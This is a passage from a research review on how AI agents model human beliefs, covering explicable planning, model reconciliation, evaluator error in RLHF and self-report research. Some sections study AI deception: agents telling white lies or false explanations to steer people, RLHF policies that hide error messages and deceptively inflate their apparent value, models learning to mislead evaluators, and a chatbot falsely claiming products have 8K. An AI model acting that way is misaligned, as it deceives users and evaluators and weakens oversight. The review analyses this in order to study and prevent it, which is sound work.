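People who only watch a robot also revise what they expect of it. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted explicable planning to allow for this. Their agent lists the features of the task that a person might misunderstand. With k such features, each either understood or not, there are 2^k possible models of the robot, and the agent keeps a probability b(M) that the person holds each one. After every action, it shifts probability towards the models that would have produced that action. A plan of T steps then has the score

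(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_M P(action t is expected | M) · b_t(M)

and the agent chooses the plan with the best balance of score and cost. Because b changes during the plan, early actions can make later ones less surprising.

Hanni and Zhang imagine a robot collecting valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor doesn't know that heat harms the robot. When the robot avoids a long corridor near the fire, the supervisor works out that it is avoiding heat. If the robot then takes a shortcut past the flames, the supervisor will be confused, even though the shortcut is the most efficient route. The planner therefore adds a small detour, which fits what the supervisor learned from the robot's earlier choice.

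They tested the idea on 60 people who watched a taxi choose which guests to collect. Distant guests paid double. Participants knew it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. Each group of 20 saw one plan and estimated the traffic after every pick-up.

| Plan | Payoff | Explicability score | What participants concluded about the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
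| Most expected in light traffic | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
| Allows for changing expectations | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

The plan that conformed to people's expectations lost money and left them with their false belief. The third plan corrected the belief without any explanation, and its payoff was only slightly below the maximum. However, the explicability scores come from the planner's formula, not from participants, so the study does not show that people found the third plan less surprising than the most profitable one. Participants also knew that the taxi had current traffic information, and the repeated questions drew their attention to the traffic, so an ordinary passenger might learn less.

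### Guessing what the agent is trying to do

A partner may understand how an agent moves and still be wrong about where it is going. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, studied these beliefs in experiments with close to 1,000 people. They borrow the idea of level-k reasoning from economics. A level-0 player ignores what others are doing, and a level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0. In their model, a level-1 person infers the agent's goal g from its actions by Bayes' rule:

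P(g | actions so far) ∝ P(g) · Π π(a|s,g)

Here π is how the person thinks someone with goal g would move. The usual choice for π is the shortest path. Yu and colleagues instead trained a network on the moves of 152 people. The network predicted 79% of the moves of 19 other people, compared with 45% for the shortest-path assumption.

In a second experiment, 300 people watched part of an agent's path and guessed its goal. When the agent took the shortest path or imitated human play, participants guessed correctly 55–60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. They did much better when the agent had trained with a bonus for making its goal easy to infer, especially if the training used the realistic π.

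The main experiment paired each of 400 people with one of five agents. Each player could reach two of four goals on a grid, and the players could not talk to each other. A pair scored only if both reached the same type of goal without colliding. The agent trained with simulated level-1 partners scored significantly higher than the other four, including one that modelled people's movements but not their beliefs (p < 0.0001).

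The advantage depends on partners paying attention to the agent. In simulations with partners who inferred the agent's goal, the agent that allowed for beliefs scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the agent that modelled only movement. With partners who ignored the agent, it scored lower, at 0.58 compared with 0.63. The result with real people therefore suggests that many of them were trying to read the agent's intentions. Like the earlier methods, this one assumes that people form beliefs in a stable way, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may change as people get used to AI systems.

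### Conform, compensate or correct

An agent that has inferred that its human partner holds a false belief can conform to that belief, as explicable policy search largely does, or compensate for it, as the Lunar Lander agent did by translating button presses. It can also correct the belief.

At the true damage probability of 0.1, conforming to Ana's belief means sending her robot by the covered route, which costs her 5 a trip, when the open route would cost 1.2. An agent could compensate by sending the robot into the rain when she asks for the covered route. That would save her 3.8 a trip, but the agent would be relying on an estimate of what damage costs her to override a clear instruction. Correcting her belief takes some of her time. If an explanation costs her the equivalent of 10, the savings exceed that by the third trip, but for a single delivery conforming has the lower total cost.

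The options also differ in how they affect what people go on to believe. Conforming can hide the evidence that would correct someone's belief, as it did for the taxi's watchers, and so can compensating. If a player thinks "left" moves them up and the agent moves them up whenever they press it, every press confirms the mistake, and the player will use the wrong controls once the assistance stops. If a friend then explains the real controls, an agent that doesn't update its estimate of the player's beliefs will turn correct presses into wrong ones. Compensation is most useful for beliefs that are hard to put into words, such as how far a joystick turns a vehicle.

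### Explaining one missing fact

Correcting a belief by explanation requires knowing which belief is wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that make the robot's plan the best one in that model. Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm that has to carry a block elsewhere. The robot may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

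A person who knows none of this expects three actions: pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot's plan has four because it tucks its arm before moving. The robot can explain the extra action just by telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person's model includes that fact, no plan has fewer than four actions, so the robot doesn't need to mention its torso.

This explanation can stop working if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it. They will then expect five actions and think the robot has skipped one. A more robust explanation covers both that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. The plan then stays optimal in the person's model whatever else they learn about the robot.

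To find the shortest explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model, changes one fact at a time to match the robot's, and checks whether the plan has become optimal. In test problems about a planetary rover, one or two facts were enough even though the models had ten differences. The search can be slow. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

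Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the person's model was known and in the same format as the robot's, but acknowledged that a real robot would have to learn it. They ran their tests without people, making each "human" model by deleting random parts of the robot's. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), later user studies with maps found that people understood such explanations and considered them necessary.

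An agent can also combine explaining its plan with conforming to what the human expects. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) points out that explaining may take too much communication, and that there may be no plan that meets the human's expectations. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner that weighs the two, so it can accept a slightly worse plan that needs less explaining.

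### When the agent doesn't know what the person thinks

Some later methods look for an explanation that works for every model the person might have. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) instead trains a stand-in for the person's model to predict how an explanation would affect their view of the robot's actions. The paper questions whether physics fitted as in the Lunar Lander study would help here, because the fitted physics may predict someone's actions without matching how they think about the task. If it doesn't match, the effect of an explanation is hard to predict. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) still assumes the agent has an approximate human model.

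*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a method that keeps a probability for each model a person might hold and updates it during a conversation. The paper analyses data from 184 people who debated with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. Participants said how confident they were in each argument and ranked four overall views of the venue after every round. The method uses earlier rounds to learn each person's tendency to exaggerate or understate probabilities, and allows for it.

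It predicted the rankings significantly better than earlier argument-based methods in almost every comparison. It also did better than a plain Bayesian update in rounds two to four, but not in the fifth, and it was no better than that update at estimating belief in individual arguments. Unlike most studies of belief inference, this one checked its estimates against each person's stated beliefs. But those beliefs were about a venue, not about what actions do, and the method relied on people stating their confidence.

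An agent can also wait for the person to reveal the difference. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this with a wheelchair-mounted arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the user's model, because describing a whole mental model would be cumbersome. Their robot needs only a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model compares the question with the robot's records to determine whether the robot has no record of this type of object, hasn't detected this particular one, can't do the action or is waiting for some condition. The user can then correct the robot, for example by objecting that a drawer is closed, and the robot updates its records.

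In 40 test scenes, run three times each, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of failures caused by an unmet condition. The 79% rose to 92% when the researchers added a glossary of odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its product name. The tests didn't measure whether users understood the explanations, and Besch and colleagues leave a user study to future work. The method also needs someone to notice a problem. Ana would never ask why her robot stays under cover, because she expects it to.

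*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robot that also starts the conversation when a person does something it did not predict. Neither the robot nor the person is presumed correct at the outset, and each can add facts to the other's model. The paper describes an experiment about preparing a dinner party but reports no results.

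### Changing beliefs for the agent's convenience

An agent that can predict how people's beliefs change could change them to serve its own goals. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, argue that this requires neither malice nor a misunderstanding of human values. An agent whose only goal is its team's success may find that a false statement works best.

In one study, 147 people answered questions about a rescue team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a rescuer falsely reports that an area is clear to steer a teammate elsewhere. In another, the rescuer explains a detour by claiming that one door is blocked, because listing all the real obstacles would take longer. Opinions were split, and few people were neutral. About 60% accepted the false explanation when the teammate was a robot, and people were generally less comfortable with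 misleading a human, whether a person or a robot did it. No one answered as the person being misled, so the study provides little evidence about what users would accept from their own machines.

The original model reconciliation method requires every change to the person's model to agree with the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule the planner could deceive people. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily.

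The rule leaves two gaps. First, it lets a robot choose between true explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that several explanations may be equally short and that users value them differently. An agent could therefore pick whichever is most likely to win agreement. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a successful explanation as one that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's updated model. An explanation can meet that definition without giving the person the facts they would most want. Second, the rule covers only statements, so it does not apply to Tian and colleagues' robot arm, which led people towards the truth by showing them more drift than it really had.

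Their simulations also show that an agent can try to change a person's mind without being directly rewarded for it. In one, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays but hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. The agent was rewarded only for finishing the task and interfering as little as possible. It still pushed hard early on, because the person would need less help later if they switched to the right tray. The penalty for interference, which might look like a safeguard, therefore gave the agent a reason to persuade them.

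Tian and colleagues assume here that "the robot knows best". That is reasonable when the other trays are full, but the same calculation would favour changing someone's mind if their choice were merely inconvenient for the robot. Anyone can check the arm to see whether what the agent taught about drift is true, but only the person can judge what they prefer. An agent that cannot tell beliefs from values therefore cannot tell whether it is correcting someone or talking them out of what they want.

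## Evaluators who misread what an AI system did

People who compare the work of AI models often see only a log, a summary or a final answer, and have to guess the rest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. These evaluators may have understood how hands and balls behave, but they were wrong about what had happened. The effect on learning is the same as when a vacuum's owner is wrong about hardwood, because the agent treats their approval as praise for something they didn't mean to praise.

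### Feedback on what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what an agent learns from such feedback. The evaluator sees observations o, such as a log, which reveal only part of the true sequence of states s. They form a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the log. If G(s) is the total reward of a sequence, the log is worth this much to them:

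G_B(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s), summing over every sequence s

The evaluator then chooses between two logs by noisy rationality, valuing each log at G_B. B can be any set of probabilities, so the evaluator need not reason well. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If a given sequence always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF assigns that sequence the value of its log, G_B, up to an added constant. The agent then maximises this apparent value.

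In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user dislikes not being told. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure.

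Suppose the evaluator thinks these are equally likely. The short log is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 to them, while a log with an error message is worth −4. With β = 1, they prefer the short log 88% of the time. If they knew it concealed a failure, they would prefer it only 27% of the time.

The table gives the average value of each policy in two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when they see the short log.

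| What the agent does after the drivers | True value (installation works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (installation works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the agent should try it and show any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. When the installation rarely works, the agent should stop without trying it. But the suspicious evaluator would probably assume the short log hides a failure, so RLHF trains the agent to try the installation anyway and show the errors.

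The evaluator's 50% estimate might have been accurate when training began. But once the agent has learned to hide errors, every short log conceals a failure. An evaluator who realised this would value a short log at −5, so hiding errors would look worse than showing them. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. They consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

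### Looking better, and paying to look good

Lang and colleagues define two errors in the evaluator's estimate of a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. They average both over a policy's runs and compare the policy with a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference.
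- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value.

Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Attempting the hopeless installation is overjustification. It removes an underestimate of 5.4 but lowers the true value to the user by 3.5. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

Their theorem assumes that the states fully determine the observations. Under that assumption, if one policy has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, and a second has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. This follows because apparent value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The difference is larger for the first policy,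 which has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the second policy's, or its underestimation error lower.

### If the agent knows what the evaluator believes

An agent that knows B can interpret the same choices differently. Lang and colleagues prove how much it can learn if the choices follow noisy rationality exactly and it has unlimited comparisons. It can recover the true returns G only up to

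G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any function that some reward on states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. It is a further case of the non-identifiability that Ana's and Ben's choices showed, and it remains even though the belief is known.

In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Both versions are worth 11. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 111 for the version with suppressed errors and −89 for the other fit the feedback just as well, because they also average 11. An agent that settled on those values would hide errors even though it knew exactly what the evaluator believes.

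The ambiguity can also disappear, as it does in the paper's other example. There, the second package leaves no message when it installs normally, so a short log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent stopped. Because rewards add up state by state, the agent can calculate the value of stopping from unambiguous logs, then use the value of the short log to work out the value of a success that leaves no message.

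Lang and colleagues tested both examples, each in two settings, with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, and the version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there. The test confirms that the calculation works in tiny problems, but the agent was given the evaluator's beliefs and did not have to infer them.

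Another theorem limits the effect of small mistakes about B. If the ambiguity is zero under the true B and the assumed B is close enough to it, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in the assumed B. The multiplier can be very large when quite different returns would produce almost the same feedback.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves a related bound for a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to compute beliefs along each recorded run. Errors in the learned dynamics cause errors in the beliefs, which then cause errors in the reward. Beliefs computed this way suit only an evaluator who draws the right conclusions from what they see.

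### Beliefs about features

Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could lie behind a log of several thousand lines. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. Let λ_i(ξ) be the extent to which a run ξ really has feature i, ε_i(o) the extent to which the evaluator thinks it does after seeing o, and R_i the value they attach to the feature. Then

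true value of ξ = Σ λ_i(ξ) · R_i

feedback on o = Σ ε_i(o) · R_i

with both sums over all features. A belief model consists of the list of features, the functions λ and ε, and any known restrictions on R. An agent that has all of these can solve the second equation for R and use the result in the first. The theory also assumes that the evaluator gives exact numerical feedback on every observation.

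A simplified version of their code example shows what the belief model adds. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 5 and a security flaw at −8. She gives 5 to a clean program and to nine of ten flawed programs, because she misses their flaws. She spots the flaw in the tenth and gives it −3. An agent that assumes she saw every flaw finds that flawed programs average 4.2 and concludes that the penalty for a flaw is only 0.8. An agent that knows which flaws she missed gets the correct penalty of 8 from the tenth program. If she had missed all ten, her scores would fit any penalty, and the agent might even conclude that she likes flaws.

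Two sets of values R are indistinguishable if they predict the same feedback on everything the evaluator saw. They can still differ in the true value they assign to runs, and these differences are the remaining ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that there is no ambiguity if the real features of every possible run are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. When R is unrestricted, this condition is also necessary.

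The evaluator can therefore be wrong about many outputs, as long as the agent knows how the evaluator errs and the evaluator notices each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. Knowledge about R can fill some gaps. In another of the paper's examples, the agent knows that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons. It can then infer how much a child likes scariness from three stories that aren't scary.

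### A substitute for the exact belief model

No one has a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute model "covers" the true one if, for every R the true model allows, some values for the substitute's features give the same true value for every run and the same feedback on every observation. If the substitute covers the true model and has no ambiguity, any values for its features that reproduce the feedback also give the correct returns. A substitute that covers the true model can't have less ambiguity than the true model, so it doesn't help with flaws the evaluator never notices. A substitute covers the true model if the same linear translation turns its features into the evaluator's, both for the features a run really has and for those the evaluator thinks it has.

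They suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model as the substitute features:

1. Adapt a copy of the model so that it understands what the evaluator saw as the evaluator would.
2. Fit a linear function from that copy's activations to the evaluator's feedback.
3. Apply the same function to the activations of the original model as it reads the full behaviour.

If the evaluator only lacks information, the copy needs no adaptation and can read what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands it, one could prompt the copy to think like a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version of the model. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model that can imitate someone's answers may not represent their beliefs internally. The guarantee also weakens if evaluators only compare outputs, because comparisons reveal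 values only up to a constant. The paper is theoretical and leaves all experiments, including ones with simulated evaluators, to future work.

### How often evaluators are wrong

A false belief is easiest to measure when there is a right answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that people checking a model's programs were wrong 31.3% of the time before RLHF training and 45.7% afterwards. The training made wrong programs more convincing without making the model better at the task. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

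Preferences are harder to interpret. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes between answers from 13 models that can search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it, and added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so an advantage of one normalised unit in either kind raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

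Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway users. Some users probably assume that a cited page supports the claim, which is a false belief about the answer. Others may like having links to explore, which is a preference. We can't tell the two apart from the votes, and Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Asking voters whether they thought each source supported the claim would help.

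Groups of evaluators also differ in how they judge citations. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators took the number of references as a sign of quality, regardless of whether the references were credible or relevant. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations. An agent that discounted citations because of the votes in *Search Arena* might therefore misread evaluators who had checked the citations.

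Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict evaluators' choices, which does not reveal such errors. In the installation example, a model that values the short log at −2 predicts the evaluator's choices perfectly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar problem with corrupted labels. Corrupting one-sixth to one-third of the labels halved the reward signal in reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters, but barely changed their accuracy on pairs of answers. Evaluators may not catch the errors either. When Wu secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

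### Showing evaluators what happened next

Evaluators may also misjudge what an answer will lead to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and features, while the customer has to rely on what the chatbot says. A purchase scores −1 if it lacks the feature the customer needs. Otherwise, its score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

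Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 10,000 comparisons made by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which simulated a customer. When the simulated customer judged the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

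Liang and colleagues correct this by simulating the outcome of the purchase and showing it to the evaluator before asking for feedback. With this change, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose, and the purchase score ended above zero. The same contrast appeared when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and gave advice on online courses. The customers in these experiments were simulated, but they also report that the method improved outcomes and satisfaction in an online study with people.

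The method changes what evaluators believe instead of inferring it, much like showing Ana and Ben the test results for the parcel robot. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulator is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulator gives evaluators a new false belief. If it wrongly predicts that a cheap television will soon break, evaluators will mark down a chatbot that honestly recommends it, and the agent will conclude that they would rather pay more.

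## What happens when people are asked directly

Showing evaluators how things turned out changes what they believe. To learn what someone already believes or wants, an agent could ask them. Gong and Zhang call this impractical in their abstract without giving a reason, but research on self-report suggests five possible reasons. There may be too many quantities to ask about. People may know things they can't put into words. Their answers may differ from the beliefs that guide their actions, and they may make up a value only because someone asked for one. The questions may also delay the task or change the person who answers them. Several of these difficulties also affect an agent that only watches.

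### How many questions?

A person's believed dynamics consist of 196 probability distributions on the seven-by-seven grid that several of the earlier studies use. If any of the 49 squares could follow any other, each distribution has 48 free probabilities, because all 49 must add up to one. Stating all 9,408 numbers would take someone 26 hours at ten seconds a question.

Nobody's belief about a robot has 9,408 independent parts. A few assumptions about its structure shorten the questionnaire drastically (ignoring the edges of the grid):

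| What the agent assumes about the person's belief | Answers needed | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Any square can follow any other | 9,408 | 26 hours |
| A move ends on a neighbouring square or leaves the robot where it is | 784 | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| The same, and each button works alike on every square | 16 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Each button has one certain result, alike on every square | 4 | 40 seconds |

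The last row would be enough to identify the mistake of the simulated person who thought that "up" and "down" were swapped. Gong and Zhang's method had to infer this belief from ratings, but a real person could reveal it by answering "What does 'up' do?"

The assumed structure can be wrong. Someone who thinks the robot slips only near a pit could answer all four questions honestly without mentioning the pit. An open question, such as "Is there anywhere the buttons work differently?", might reveal this belief. This is an advantage of asking, since the person can mention a feature the designer left out of the model.

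The problem is no smaller for an agent that infers beliefs from behaviour. A choice between two clips can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so singling out one complete set of 196 distributions, with every probability in steps of a tenth, would take about 7,000 choices even if each were perfectly informative. Real choices are far less informative. A simpler model helps both approaches, since an agent could either infer what a Lunar Lander player believes about the game's seven settings or ask. The main advantage of watching is that it requires no extra work from people who are doing the task anyway.

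### Explaining a thing and predicting it

People overrate how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

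*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found the drop again in three preregistered experiments, but the results cast doubt on the usual explanation, which is that trying to explain something exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of it. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the devices they had not tried to explain. Two larger experiments included people who explained nothing, to check that the fall did not come just from rating things twice. Trying to explain a zipper made people say they knew less about how snow forms. A general loss of confidence would fit these results better, and it would make the second rating a questionable measure of understanding too.

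The wording of the question may also contribute. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions. Someone who knows which button pairs a phone with a speaker may therefore rate themselves highly without knowing anything about radio.

These findings are a reason for an agent to avoid questions like "Do you understand how this robot moves?" They matter less for questions about what an action will do, because T_H describes what follows from an action, but not why. A robot vacuum's owner who couldn't explain why the wheels slip on hardwood could still say that the robot will get stuck there. If a prediction is hard to put into words, such as the effect of moving a joystick, the agent could ask the person to point to where the vehicle will end up.

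### Drawing the path and catching the ball

People may not act on the prediction they give, even when it is clear. The best-known test uses a ball swinging on a cord. If someone cuts the cord at the end of a swing, where the ball is momentarily still, the ball drops straight down. Anywhere else, it keeps the speed it had and falls along a curve. In 1981, the psychologists Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green asked college students to draw the path. *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom* (Donley and Ashcraft, 1992) reports that 75% got it wrong. About 11% drew the ball continuing along its arc for a while before dropping.

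In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) gave students the same problem in three forms. In the catching task, students watched a pendulum on a screen and moved a bucket to where the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's fall and then showed only whether it had landed in the bucket. Each student did 240 trials of each task, then drew the ball's path on four paper diagrams.

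The researchers compared the students' actions with a model that uses correct physics but is uncertain about the pendulum's distance and the ball's exact path. This model explained the actions of 24 of the 32 students (75%) better than four models based on common misconceptions. Only seven students (22%) drew roughly correct paths, including five of the 24 whose actions best fit the correct-physics model. A student's drawings also did not predict where that student put the bucket. The average correlation between the two was 0.17, compared with 0.52 between one catching attempt and the same student's other attempts in the same situation.

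The comparison was uneven because students always drew last, made only four drawings, and worked from still pictures after watching a moving pendulum. Smith and colleagues tested the effect of the still pictures in a second experiment with 67 students, about half of whom saw the pendulum swing before drawing. Seeing it swing changed the drawings, but apparently because it gave students a different idea of the ball's speed. There was no sign that they used more accurate physics.

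In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) showed people possible paths for a ball leaving a curved tube. Adults were better at picking out the correct path when they saw the ball moving. An agent may therefore learn more about the beliefs people act on by asking which of several clips they expect, as Gong and Zhang did with the sleety road, than by asking for a description.

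Suppose a ball on a cord passes the lowest point of its swing at 2 metres per second, 1.25 metres above the level of a bucket. If someone cuts the cord at that moment, the ball falls for half a second and lands a metre further along. A student who draws the ball dropping straight down may still put the bucket in the right place. An agent that took the drawing as the student's T_H would expect a student trying to catch the ball to put the bucket directly under the cut. Seeing the bucket a metre away, it would conclude that the student wanted the ball to miss. The agent would infer the wrong reward even though the student answered sincerely and the agent observed the student's behaviour accurately.

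However, people do not always show a better understanding of physics when they act. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews many studies in which the mistakes persist. In one, about half the participants predicted on paper that a ball dropped by a moving carrier would fall straight down. In a follow-up, participants walked along a path and tried to drop a ball onto a target on the floor. About half released the ball directly above the target, so it landed past the target. People also predict that heavy objects will fall much faster than light ones, even when they can handle the objects first. Errors about mirrors were larger with real mirrors than on paper.

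There is therefore no general rule for converting what people say about physics into the beliefs they act on. Most methods assume that each person has a single T_H, but someone may use one belief for steering and another for judging a diagram. An agent that helps with steering needs to estimate the first, while an agent that draws its plan on a map for approval needs to estimate the second, and asking may be the better way to do that.

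### Reasons and prices made up on the spot

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory, much as an outsider would, because they cannot directly observe what caused it.

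Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that how reliable people's answers are depends largely on the question. They argued that people can report what they are currently paying attention to, but often have to guess why they did something. By this account, a player who has just pressed "left" can say where they expect the lander to go more reliably than they can later explain why they crashed.

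Stated values raise a different problem, because they can depend on how the question is asked. If one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another a 15% chance of $60, both are worth $9 on average, but many people choose the first and name a higher selling price for the second. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this "preference reversal" in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students reversed every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or weak incentives explained the effect, but it persisted in their 1979 experiments with real money. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing.

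If Ana's choice of route implies one cost of damage and her stated price implies another, the agent has no obvious reason to treat either as her true D. Such preference reversals are usually raised as an objection to asking people what they value, but every reversal also involves a choice, which is the kind of evidence RLHF collects. An agent that only observes choices is exposed to the same instability and can't detect it, while one that asks in two ways can at least see when the answers disagree. There was a hint of this problem in the driving study, where people gave their lowest ratings to the manoeuvre that best fitted the priorities others had stated.

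Questions can also shape the beliefs people state. Donley and Ashcraft criticise a physics test that asked students to draw an arrow for each force on a tossed coin, with longer arrows for larger forces, because the instructions suggested several forces when there was only one. In one interview study, students asked to explain their answers fell back on mistaken ideas about motion. In another, students with stubborn misconceptions reached the right answer after long discussions. Donley and Ashcraft suspect that the interviewers in the second study were teaching the students or that the students were agreeing to please them. A robot that asks "Are you worried that I'll slip on the ice?" may similarly create the belief it asks about.

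### Asking in the middle of a task

*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what constant questioning would involve. In the study, 73 students at a US military school searched buildings in a simulated town with a virtual robot. The robot scouted each building and called it safe or dangerous. The student then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took 20 seconds to put on and another 20 to take off. Students who entered a dangerous building without it lost three minutes. Each of the eight missions had 15 buildings and a ten-minute limit, so students could not wear the gear every time.

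Pynadath and colleagues used a 43-item survey to measure each student's trust in the robot, understanding of it and view of their own performance. They note that a robot could not ask all 43 questions before and after every building, because that would require 1,290 answers in a ten-minute mission, or more than two a second. Instead, they gave the survey once after each mission. Sixty-one students completed all eight missions and surveys, giving 344 answers each.

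Even well-timed questions can change the people who answer them. In Meyers and colleagues' experiments, asking people for a single explanation made them less confident about unrelated subjects. The questions at the start of the coffee study may also have affected the ratings. In the building search, every student answered the survey after each mission, so the study can't show whether the questions changed how students treated the robot in the next mission. An agent could check for such effects by questioning only some of its users and comparing their later behaviour with that of the others.

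### Why economists ask anyway

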